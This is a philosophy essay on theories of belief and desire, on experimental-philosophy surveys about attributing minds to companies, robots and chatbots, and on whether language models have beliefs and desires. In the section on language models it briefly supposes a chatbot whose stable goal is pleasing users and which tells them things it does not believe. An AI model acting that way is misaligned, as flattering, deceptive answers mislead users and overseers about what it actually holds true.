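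Smithies and Schwitzgebel also agree about how Juliet feels and what she does. To avoid a verbal dispute, Smithies follows Chalmers's advice to ask what role we want a concept to play, and then see what could play it. But Smithies wants to use the concept of belief to identify which standards of rationality apply to a person's attitude, while Schwitzgebel wants to use it to describe how the person is generally disposed to act and react. No experiment on Juliet could show which role is the right one, though surveys can show which is closer to what ordinary speakers mean.

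Whether memory contains separate representations is a factual question that reaction-time experiments and careful tests of fading memories can help answer. If the right cue suddenly brings a forgotten name back in full, the name was probably in memory all along. If only part of the name comes back, whatever the cue, that fits better with a memory that has worn away.

Schwitzgebel expects the two theories to differ about children as well. Developmental psychologists argue about the age at which children know that hidden objects still exist, or that other people can have false beliefs. If a child stores the relevant representation at a particular moment, each child gains the knowledge at a definite age, and a test that gives a different age must be too easy or too hard. If the knowledge is a bundle of dispositions that builds up unevenly, equally good tests should give different ages. A representationalist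 could still explain such results by saying that the child had stored the representation but couldn't yet use it in every task. To rule that out, researchers would have to learn what changes inside a child between failing one test and passing the next.

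## What wanting is: a disposition to act, a feeling or a reward signal

If Ben says that Ana wants a cup of tea, he expects her to make one. He also expects the thought of tea to please her, her mind to keep returning to it, and having some to seem like a good idea to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists effects like these and sorts theories of desire by which effect they treat as essential. With tea, the effects occur together, so nobody needs to ask which one is the desire.

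Two other cases are harder. A father wants his daughter to do well, even while he is thinking only about his tax return. A smoker has decided to quit, and for a month he constantly craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't.

### Readiness to act

On the most widely held theory, people want something if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Stalnaker's joint definition of belief and desire is a version of this theory.

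The dispositional theory still seems to count too much as wanting. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will lead to a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Millikan and others would answer that a desire has the function of bringing about what is desired, and that his belief has no such function.

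In *Reason and Desire* (1988), the philosopher Michael Smith uses direction of fit to argue that desire is tied to action. To have a motive is to have a goal, and a goal, like a desire, is something the world is supposed to match. A belief is supposed to match the world, so no belief can be a motive. Smith has also described this difference in causal terms. When Ana sees rain, her belief that it is dry outside tends to disappear, but her desire to stay dry remains and leads her to get the umbrella.

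Some philosophers think that judging an action to be good can move a person to act without any desire. Smith can accept that such a judgement rationally leads to a desire, but not that the judgement itself is the motive. His argument shows at most that people need a desire to be moved to act, which doesn't imply that every desire disposes someone to act.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to show that some desires involve no disposition to act. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who care a great deal about the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but their bodies can't produce behaviour of any kind, and they aren't even disposed to behave. If they can want the sun to come out, wanting doesn't require a disposition to act.

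An obvious reply is that the Weather Watchers would do something about the weather if they could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if such broad conditions are allowed, anyone who wants anything automatically counts as disposed to act. A brick isn't soluble just because it would dissolve if it were made of salt. A better reply is that the Weather Watchers have only wishes. Strawson simply says that they have desires, and a defender of the action theory needn't accept this. But people have desires like theirs. Someone might want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of anything she does, and it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really want it.

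The action theory fits the father fairly well, because he would run upstairs if he heard his daughter cry out. It has more trouble with how much he wants her to do well. The theory measures this by the desire's power over what he does, which drops when he is sleepy or in a low mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent in such a mood doesn't seem to care any less about the child. The theory also implies that the smoker most wants not to smoke, since he isn't smoking. He might agree, but the theory leaves out what makes the month so hard.

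### Readiness to feel pleasure

Strawson thinks desire is linked first of all to being pleased if something comes about and unhappy if it doesn't. The Weather Watchers can have such feelings without being able to move. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* defends a revised version, in which the relevant feelings are those people have when they imagine getting what they want.

Smithies changes it because of cases like Charlotte's. She once saw an odd sport called bossaball on television and would love to see it again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest as soon as she believed either that she would see it or that she wouldn't. So she isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will see it again, but she does enjoy imagining it. He adds that the revised view explains how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass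 of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel.

Smithies also argues that people can be moved to do something they don't want to do. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off, but not in order to hear anything. Smithies says the man has no desire to turn on radios, because the thought of doing so gives him no pleasure. In a case adapted from Lewis, a madman's pain feels as unpleasant as anyone else's, but it drives him to keep his hand over a flame. Intuitively, he still wants the pain to stop.

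A functionalist has a good answer to the case of the madman. Lewis identified a state by what it typically does in creatures of a given kind, as with the faulty pocket calculator, and the madman's state makes most people pull their hands away. The same answer doesn't work for the Weather Watchers, since no member of their species has ever moved.

The pleasure theory has trouble with things people do without enjoying them. In Fred Feldman's example, Bob's car has broken down and he has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to be getting closer to his beer, and that if he isn't, he doesn't want to take the walk. Bob might well say, "I don't want to walk, but I need to." Smithies says the same about someone who does his duty without any pleasure in the thought of it. *AI Wellbeing*, by contrast, treats it as conceivable that an agent's desire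 to do its duty could involve no pleasure, and people do talk both ways about such cases.

The father and the smoker's craving both fit this theory. If the father became depressed and felt nothing when he thought about his daughter's future, Smithies could say that the depression blocks his disposition to feel pleasure without removing it. However, Smithies also accepts that an animal that can't imagine things being different has likes and dislikes but no desires, which is a surprising claim about a simple creature looking for food.

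### Seeing something as good

Perhaps to want something is just to believe that it is good. This view, which may go back to Socrates, would explain why people are usually moved to do what they think is good. One difficulty is that a smoker can want a cigarette while thinking that having one would be bad.

Lewis found a more technical difficulty in the fact that rational people revise their beliefs and desires differently. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ben will come to her party and a 50 per cent chance that his coming would be good, and that the two are independent. This gives four equally likely cases. A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the case in which Ben stays away and his coming would not have been good. His coming would be good in two of the remaining three cases, so her confidence in that rises from 1/2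 to 2/3.

In decision theory, how much she wants him to come depends on how good she expects things to be if he comes. The news didn't rule out either of the cases in which he comes, so that expected value is still 1/2. Her belief has changed but her desire hasn't, although she has reasoned perfectly. Defenders of the view can reply that the relevant belief is that his coming would be good *supposing that he comes*. Her confidence in that also stays at 1/2.

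Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid both difficulties by comparing desire to perception. On their view, to want something is for it to *appear* good, and things can appear good to people who don't believe they are, just as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The smoker's cigarette appears good in this way. A father busy with his taxes still wants his daughter to do well, even though her doing well isn't appearing good to him at that moment. The view would have to count him as wanting it because he is disposed to have that appearance. Rats are also a problem. They seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears *good* to them, unless this just means that it attracts them.

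### Dopamine and reward

The philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder agree that the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of the other things people associate with wanting. Morillo holds that the release of dopamine is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder argues that the system's output is a kind of unconscious learning, and that pleasure is only one of its effects. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this learning.

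In a simple model of reward learning, the learning signal is the reward an animal gets minus the reward it expected. If juice is worth 10 and the animal expected 4, the signal is +6. The animal then expects more next time and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Once it expects the full 10, the signal is zero. The animal still wants juice, so the desire can't be the signal. On Schroeder's theory, the desire corresponds to the 10, that is, to the juice counting as a reward.

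In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) instead identifies desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding. The two versions seem to differ about disappointments. Chris Heathwood describes a sports lover, whom Smithies calls Annika, who spends years trying to see bossaball again and then finds that she doesn't enjoy it. If her reward system would no longer have treated the game as a reward, Schroeder's version implies that she didn't want to see it, while Pober's implies that she did, as most people would say.

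The best-known evidence about dopamine and desire comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's work on rats, which Smithies describes. When Berridge raised the rats' dopamine by injecting amphetamine, they ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often than before when they ate it. Such rats may even go after food that they seem to find disgusting, since they wipe their mouths and shake their heads when they eat it. Rats with too little dopamine take so little interest in food that they may starve unless someone feeds them, yet they show the usual signs of pleasure when they taste sugar. Berridge says that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately, and he puts both words in quotation marks.

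The results count heavily against Morillo's view, because the rats with too little dopamine still seem to enjoy sugar. They don't directly support Schroeder's, since they link dopamine to effort and provide little evidence about learning. Some evidence also suggests that both "wanting" and "liking" are partly separate from reward learning, which makes it less likely that one system explains everything.

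Smithies thinks his own theory survives. The rats probably take no pleasure in the prospect of the disgusting food, so he says they are driven to eat it without wanting it, like Quinn's man with the radios. This is consistent, but it means that a rat's behavior could never show that it wants something unless we also know how the rat feels when it imagines getting it.

Schroeder's theory explains why the father's desire stays just as strong when he is tired. His daughter's doing well still counts as the same reward, and tiredness only weakens the desire's effect on what he does. But the theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days without being moved by them or feeling anything about them, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. To accept this, we would have to treat "desire" as the name of a natural kind whose nature scientists discover. A review of Schroeder's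 *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also questions his move from the nature of reward in learning theory to the nature of reward in the everyday sense, in which people get something they want. The review points out that everyday rewards are things people deserve or knowingly work for, so the two senses of "reward" may not refer to the same thing.

### Two senses of "want"

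Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that "want" is ambiguous. In an example he takes from Justin Gosling, Gosling has been working all morning and longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up to go, a note arrives from a depressed friend, and with a sinking heart he goes to visit the friend instead. It seems true that Gosling didn't want to visit his friend at all, but it also seems true that he must have wanted to, since nobody forced him.

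Heathwood explains this by distinguishing two kinds of desire:

- A behavioural desire disposes someone to try to get a thing. Anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it in this sense, and the strength of the desire depends on what the person would choose. This may tell us only how a person ranks the options, not how much more they want one than another.
- A genuine attraction involves finding the thing appealing and being at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. In this sense, people often do things that they have no desire to do.

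A person's disposition to act on a desire can be much stronger or weaker than the feeling that comes with it. In Feldman's example, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She wants not to be eaten by one. If strength depends on what she would choose or pay for, this is one of the strongest desires she has all day, but she feels nothing about it.

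Heathwood is mainly interested in well-being. The smoker gets what he most wants all month, in the behavioural sense, yet he has a terrible month. This makes sense if well-being depends on getting what attracts us, because he is attracted to the cigarettes he goes without.

But the smoker also has an urge to smoke while he chooses not to, and this needn't be the same as finding cigarettes appealing. Derek Parfit imagined a drug whose users wake up each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, though neither the injection nor its effects are pleasant. An addict like this might be more like Berridge's rats than like Gosling longing for his walk. So wanting may involve at least three different things: what people choose, what they feel driven to do and what appeals to them.

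### Wanting as part of the content

All these theories can treat wanting as something a person does with a content, such as "Ana stays dry". Mendelovici treats believing something as representing it as a fact, and says that wanting it might be representing it as good, desirable or rewarding. Beliefs and desires would then differ in content. Schroeder also appeals to reward, but for him a representation is a desire because of its role in learning, and it needn't represent anything *as* rewarding.

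Mendelovici suggests that the experience of desiring something includes a rough sense that it is good, which the person would spell out differently on different occasions, for instance as "good for me" or "pleasant". As with "bachelor", there may be no fact about which of these the person had in mind. The father's standing desire, like a standing belief, has its content because he would accept that content as his own.

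On this view, it is hard to explain how wanting something differs from believing that it is good. Mendelovici says that to represent a content is, by default, to accept it as true. The smoker who wants a cigarette then seems to accept that it would be good, which he denies. Mendelovici could say that the smoker represents the cigarette as pleasant and denies only that it would be good for him. That works for the smoker, but less well for Parfit's addict, who knows that the injection won't be pleasant. Smith would object that a representation of how things are isn't the right kind of state to be a goal. Mendelovici could answer that desires also have a typical causal role, since the essay on belief leaves room for one, but then that role would be what explains why a desire moves anyone to act.

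### One state or several

Many functionalists and interpretationists hold that to want something is to have enough of the usual features of desire, including readiness to act, pleasure, a sense that the thing is good, and attention that keeps returning to it. They don't treat any one of these as essential. Even Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now counts dispositions to feel as well as dispositions to act as part of what it is to want something for its own sake.

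This seems to fit everyday use best. The father is ready to help his daughter, the thought of her doing well pleases him, and he notices anything that affects her. Each of these can vary with his mood without changing how much he wants her to do well. The smoker's craving has many of the same features, and his decision to quit has a different set of them. A bare list of features isn't enough, though, because people sometimes use "want" for one part of the cluster and deny it of another, as Gosling's case shows. Heathwood says we could also describe his distinction as one state with two strengths, its influence on the will and its felt intensity, and that his argument doesn't depend on which description we choose.

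If a single mechanism produced all these features, that would be a good reason to say that "want" refers to it. To look for one, researchers could give volunteers a drug that changes their dopamine levels and ask them about things they already care about, such as a child's exam results. They could measure how hard people work for each outcome, how much they enjoy imagining it, how often it comes to mind and how well they learn from it. If all four rose and fell together, Schroeder's hope of finding one common cause would be much more plausible. If people worked less hard but still enjoyed imagining the outcome and insisted that they wanted it just as much, they would be using "want" for more than the drive that dopamine produces. "Want" might then be like "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals that people had never needed to tell apart.

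## What ordinary speakers attribute to people, companies and robots

Theories of belief and desire often rest on what ordinary speakers would say. Lewis built his definitions out of platitudes that everyone is supposed to know, and Stich checked his verdict on Mrs T by asking people. Experimental philosophers study what people say more systematically, by giving short stories and questions to people who have never studied philosophy. Several of their studies bear on whether attributing a belief or desire to something commits a speaker to its having experiences. If it does, people should refuse to attribute beliefs and desires to things they think feel nothing, and companies and robots are obvious test cases.

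### What a company can want

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences about the imaginary Acme Corporation sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences about what Acme believed, knew, wanted, intended or had decided had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6. Five others about experiences such as joy and pain averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the study with 51 students in Pittsburgh. Saying that Acme wants to change its corporate image scored 6.1, and saying that it believes its profit margin will soon increase scored 5.8. Saying that it feels great joy scored 2.9, and saying that it feels excruciating pain scored 1.6.

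Knobe and Prinz also found that people were willing to say that Acme regrets its recent decision (6.1) but not that Acme is feeling regret (2.8). They concluded that ordinary people distinguish states that require experience from those that don't, and don't think companies have experiences.

But the two sentences about regret differ in more than the word "feeling", since only the first specifies what the regret is about. Adam Arico varied these two things separately, in sentences such as "McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's ruling". Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that the word "feeling" made no difference to the ratings, but mentioning the court's ruling made the sentences sound much more natural. This fits the Pittsburgh result for the claim that Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, which the students rated 4.0, the highest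 for any of the five experiences. The urge was also the only experience of the five with a business purpose.

Sytsma and Machery also object that a company can't do the things that go with joy or pain, such as smiling or crying out. They asked 22 more students about Acme's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People may reject the sentence about pain for much the same reason as the one about the burrito, without considering whether there is anything it is like to be Acme. This would also explain a result from Knobe and Prinz, who described an enchanted chair that thinks, makes plans and complains when people don't do as it asks. The chair isn't made of flesh, but it behaves like an individual, and people gave an average of 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether it could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8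 for Acme.

Companies are also a poor test of whether belief requires experience, because they consist of conscious people. If Acme believes that its profits will rise, presumably somebody who works there does too. Reuter describes a study by Phelan, Arico and Nichols in which people replacing a group's name with a pronoun tended to choose a plural one when the sentence was about a mental state. This suggests that they had the members in mind. In an unpublished study by Arico and colleagues, people tended to rate claims such as "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. That is a problem for a fictionalist like Toon, but not for someone who thinks that only conscious beings want things. "The family has flu" is also literally true, even though only the family's members are ill.

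### A human brain or a processor

Robots have no conscious parts, so they make a cleaner test. Bryce Huebner described a character called David as either a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor. About 95 people each read one of the four versions and rated how much they agreed that David believes that two plus two is four, and that he feels pain. The belief ratings did not differ significantly between versions, but the human with a human brain scored significantly higher for pain than the other three. When David was a human with a processor, 11 of 25 people agreed that he felt pain and eight disagreed. In a second study of about 110 people, Huebner asked about happiness instead of pain and found a similar but smaller difference.

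This suggests that people care more about what something is made of when they attribute pain than when they attribute belief. Huebner reports that when Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to say that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. But Huebner's study had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in belief, and the gap between the ordinary human and the robot with a processor was close to statistical significance. Believing that two plus two is four also requires very little of David. People might be less willing to say that he believes his sister resents him.

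### Two groups of mental states, or three

Knobe, Prinz and Huebner all decided in advance which states involve experience. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner instead derived the groupings from people's answers. More than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters, among them a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead person and God, by answering questions such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. Two factors accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the answers. Characters that people thought capable of hunger also scored high on fear, pain and pleasure, and the researchers called this factor Experience. The other, which they called Agency, covered capacities such as planning, memory and thought. The result looks much like the philosophers' distinction between what a state feels like and what it is about.

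In Gray's study, each person considered only one mental capacity. Weisman and colleagues later had each person rate a single character, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of capacities. Their results, published in 2017, were more complicated, with three groups of capacities that they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain and fear; heart included embarrassment and pride; and mind included seeing, remembering and making choices. In 2019 Bertram Malle found roughly the same three groups using different questions.

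Reuter suggests that emotions may form a group of their own because they both feel like something and are about something. If so, philosophers should have expected three groups. It is harder to explain why seeing is grouped with remembering and not with pain, because philosophers treat seeing something red as a standard example of an experience.

### The robot that sees red

In the best-known study of this question, *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) argue that ordinary people and philosophers think about experience very differently. Participants read stories about Jimmy, a robot that looks nothing like a human. In one story, Jimmy has to pick out a red box from among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door, which he does. In another, the red box gives him an electric shock, and he doesn't try to move it again. Participants rated whether Jimmy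 saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

When asked about Jimmy, a simple robot, people without philosophical training gave an average of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. Those with a philosophical background gave 3.48 for seeing red and also denied that Jimmy felt pain. If ordinary people thought of both states as experiences, and thought that simple robots have none, they would have said no to both. Wyrwa (2022) notes in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that a project to replicate forty studies in experimental philosophy again found the difference between the two groups' answers about red.

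Many critics say that "saw red" can mean either having a certain visual experience or just picking up information about colour, as an automatic door might be said to see people coming. Fiala, Arico and Nichols therefore let people choose from several descriptions of what the robot, Jimmy, did, including that it detected green, saw green or identified the green box. Only 7 out of 25 people (28 per cent) chose "saw green" for Jimmy, compared with 16 out of 28 (57 per cent) for Timmy, a student who did the same task.

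Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, replies that 57 per cent is suspiciously low for a person with normal eyesight, and that something about the list probably discouraged people from choosing "saw". When he repeated the study with 90 people, using blue as the colour, 42 per cent chose "saw" for Jimmy and 67.5 per cent for Timmy. He then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", and just over half chose it for Jimmy. So whether people say that a robot sees depends a good deal on the other answers available and on whether the sentence mentions an object.

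Sytsma and Ozdemir replaced "see" with "experience", and the ratings hardly changed. This is a good answer to the critics only if ordinary speakers use "experience" as philosophers do, and Reuter cites a study of everyday conversation, which Sytsma co-wrote, showing that they don't.

Wyrwa objects more generally that red and pain are only two examples. To find out whether people recognise what all experiences have in common, researchers would have to ask about every kind of experience and about mental states that aren't experiences. Other studies have asked about dreaming and vividly imagining things, and people's answers are closer to their answers about pain. This makes sense if Sellars was right about perception words. On his view, someone who says that Jimmy saw the red box is partly talking about the box and endorsing Jimmy's verdict on it. Someone who says that Jimmy dreamed of a red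 box has no actual box to talk about, so they are mostly talking about his experience.

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma now thinks instead that people take colours to be in objects and pains to be in parts of the body, and believe that both exist whether or not anyone notices them. When Reuter and Sytsma described a wounded soldier who says during the battle that he feels nothing, 70.2 per cent of people said that he had a pain he didn't feel. Other researchers have found that such answers vary a lot with the context.

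### Knowing without believing

All these studies treat "believe" as if its meaning were clear. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave passers-by on a campus in Wisconsin a candy bar for answering one question about one story. In the main example, Kate has carefully learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death for an exam. When the teacher announces that there is a minute left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", which is right, but thinks she is guessing. Thirty people said whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and thirty others said whether she believed it. The study used four other stories in the same way:

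| Story | Said the person knew | Said the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| A driver has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly heads for it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has good evidence that athletes are as able as other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who has just seen a film about aliens in the taps screams when her friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
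| A husband explains away obvious signs of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it, and many of these people seem to disagree. The professor is much like Juliet, the teacher whose grading doesn't match her convictions about race. Smithies cited Juliet's knowledge as one reason to say that she has the belief, but few of the people in Wisconsin would have accepted that inference.

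Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that "believe" can refer to an occurrent or a standing state, and that knowledge requires only a standing belief. Kate doesn't consciously endorse the date, but she learned it, it is still in her memory, and it presumably guides her answer. Her panic only masks her disposition to recall it, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. They also suspect that the professor's bad behaviour influenced people's answers about her. When they repeated the studies with questions designed to bring out the standing sense, the results reversed and fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

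This shows that people can use "believe" for stored information if the question leads them to, but not that they usually do. In *Knowing What You Don't Believe*, a 2010 post giving an early report of their results, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also describe asking what the person in the story *thought*. The answers were very close to those for "believed", except in Kate's case, where they were closer to those for "knew". Apparently many people would say that Kate thought Elizabeth died in 1603 but didn't believe it, so the choice between everyday words like "think" and "believe" seems to matter here. This result is strange if the two words name the same state, but less so if "believe" suggests some confidence. The dispute continued after Rose and Schaffer's reply, and *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies that count against the philosophers' usual assumption.

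Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, explain the conflicting results by distinguishing two everyday notions of belief. Thin belief only requires representing something as true and storing it. Thick belief requires more, such as openly agreeing with it, caring about it or acting on it. On this view, Kate and the frightened woman have the thin belief but not the thick one, which is why people hesitate. The proposal seems right about these cases, and it suggests another reading of the results about companies and robots. When people say that David believes that two plus two is four, they may be crediting him only with stored information. Neither notion fits Smithies's theory very well, because Kate has the thin belief without any feeling of conviction, and thick belief requires more than a feeling.

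### Chatbots

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) reviews surveys of how people regard chatbots. In 2024 Colombatto and Fleming explained to people what consciousness is and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. In a 2025 survey by Global Dialogues of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. People were more impressed by a chatbot that gradually changed its tone or asked questions unprompted than by one that expressed sympathy.

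These figures don't show whether such attributions became more or less common between the two surveys, because the questions were too different. Someone who thinks there is a one per cent chance that ChatGPT is conscious counts among the two-thirds, and someone who wondered about it for one evening may count among the third. The figures are also about consciousness rather than belief or desire. A person can say that a chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, or wants to be helpful, without having a view on whether it is conscious. Shevlin calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply to something depends relatively little on how it works inside. Huebner's results about David suggest that ordinary people treat them this way.

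It is also hard to tell whether people mean what they say. Shevlin compares some chatbot users to readers of a novel, who talk about what a character wants without thinking the character exists. Others would stand by their words on reflection. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, tried to get it legal representation, which suggests he meant his claim literally. Most users are probably somewhere in between, and some may not know how seriously they mean it.

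### From what people say to what the words refer to

Even if everyone agreed that a robot has beliefs, they could all be wrong. How much the surveys matter depends on what determines the reference of "belief".

If a description fixes what "belief" and "desire" refer to, ordinary speakers' answers matter a good deal. The answers about David are some evidence that "only a creature with experiences has beliefs" isn't one of Lewis's platitudes. The evidence is indirect, because people can apply a word skilfully without being able to say what guides them, and small changes in a question's wording can change their answers a lot.

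If samples fix what "belief" refers to, the surveys show much less about its reference. In Putnam's example, nobody in 1750 had the concept of hydrogen, even though all water contained hydrogen. Similarly, Sytsma and Machery could be right that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of experience even if the states people call beliefs get their content from experience. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can therefore accept all these results, as long as they don't claim that everyone already has their theory in mind.

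What people say after learning more would be better evidence than their first answers. Burge's patient took back his claim about arthritis after his doctor corrected him, but Huebner's readers had no chance to revise their answers. Someone could tell them that David has no experiences of any kind and ask whether they were wrong to say that he believes two plus two is four. People who answered yes would be treating experience as essential to belief, even though their first answers gave no sign of it.

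Some of the researchers draw only limited conclusions from their own data. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat people's everyday attribution of beliefs to language models as a reason to think the models have them, though other evidence could defeat it. They grant that everyone who thinks these models have minds may be mistaken. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel don't think that asking non-philosophers can generally settle philosophical disputes. They wanted to show only that it isn't absurd to say that Kate knows Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. Surveys are better at showing that a word has more than one use, and "believe" probably does. If so, philosophers who disagree about whether Kate believes that Elizabeth died then may be asking about two different states, and she could have one without the other.

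## What each view implies for language models

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the program turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. Each layer adjusts a word's numbers based on the words before it, so the numbers for "sat" may reflect that a cat did the sitting. Developers train the model by giving it the beginnings of existing texts and slightly changing its weights, the numbers that govern these calculations, so that it assigns the real next word a higher probability. To turn the model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, they train it further on ratings of its answers. The chatbot writes a reply by picking a likely next word, adding it to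 the text and repeating the process.

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot what to pack for Bergen in November, and it tells him to take an umbrella because it will probably rain. If Ana had said this, he would assume that she believed Bergen was rainy and wanted to help him. Theories of belief and desire differ on whether the chatbot has that belief and desire too, and each theory's answer depends on a disputed premise.

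### Representing Bergen as rainy

Representationalists will ask whether anything inside the chatbot represents Bergen as rainy, and whether that representation does what beliefs do. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models have inner representations. They go through the conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that models meet them:

- The inner states must carry information about the world and affect what the system does. One small model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position on the board from its inner activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed too.
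- On some theories, relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as on a map. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had only ever processed text, the numerical codes for some shades of red, and it could then work out codes for shades of blue.
- On theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, the states must have a function. Training keeps the weights that predict text well, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Mutations are random and changes in training aren't, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters.

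Fodor also required that representations take part in recognisable reasoning, and the evidence for this is more mixed. One model trained to do clock arithmetic first memorised the answers and later developed a general method. But the Othello model may choose its moves using thousands of separate rules, and some models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" couldn't use it in the form "B is A".

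Representations also have to guide behaviour in a stable way to count as beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether they do in language models. Some programs built on these models write and test software over many steps and revise their plans when something fails, which looks like acting on beliefs to reach a goal. However, training may leave a patchwork of conflicting tendencies. The goal also comes from a user's instructions, but that seems a minor point, since Ana may want to finish a report only because her boss asked for it. A session often starts with no memory of earlier ones, but that isn't decisive either, because a person with amnesia can have beliefs for an afternoon.

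The patchwork is a more serious problem. If a small change in Ben's wording changes what the chatbot tells him about Bergen, it is hard to say what the chatbot believes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Alternatively, the chatbot might have one stable goal, such as pleasing users, and tell them things it doesn't believe. To support this second explanation, we would need evidence about what goes on inside the model, because a chatbot that is lying and one that has no belief about Bergen can give the same answers.

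For functionalists, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how much of human psychology belongs to the causal role of belief. Lewis required a state to fit only most of the platitudes about belief. A state that came from text about Bergen's weather and leads to advice about umbrellas fits several of them, so he could count it as a belief if it is stable enough. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's psychological laws include the discomfort people feel at evidence against their beliefs, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* concludes that language models are unlikely to meet such conditions. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the difficulty of choosing between these standards. A very detailed account of belief may exclude a system merely because it lacks a human quirk, while a very loose one attributes beliefs to chess computers.

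### Whether interpretation is enough

Interpretationists can judge a language model by its behaviour, without looking inside it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three tests of whether beliefs and desires explain something's behaviour well. Predictions based on them should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to work out. An apple's "desire" to fall fails because nobody can say independently when the apple has it. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA fails because anyone who treats it as a table of stock replies can predict both its successes and its mistakes.

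Today's chatbots do much better on these tests. It may be true that the chatbot only predicts the next word, but this doesn't tell Ben what it will say about Bergen. He can predict its answer quickly by assuming that it knows about Norwegian weather and wants to help. Sometimes he will be wrong, but Ana's beliefs don't explain her shivering or her slips of the tongue either. If good predictions are all that belief requires, there is a strong case that chatbots have beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) take the same interpretationist approach to desire in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

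Lederman and Mahowald also consider a rival explanation, that a language model is like a library or a photocopier and only passes on what people have written. This view can account for new sentences too. For example, a program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its texts, giving "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it still has meaning because its words and structure come from human writing.

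New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no human text had used it for him. This is simple to explain if the model intended to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald see problems with attributing the reference to the developers, the user or the reader instead. For example, if a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could use the noise to predict the next day's weather, but it wouldn't be a word.

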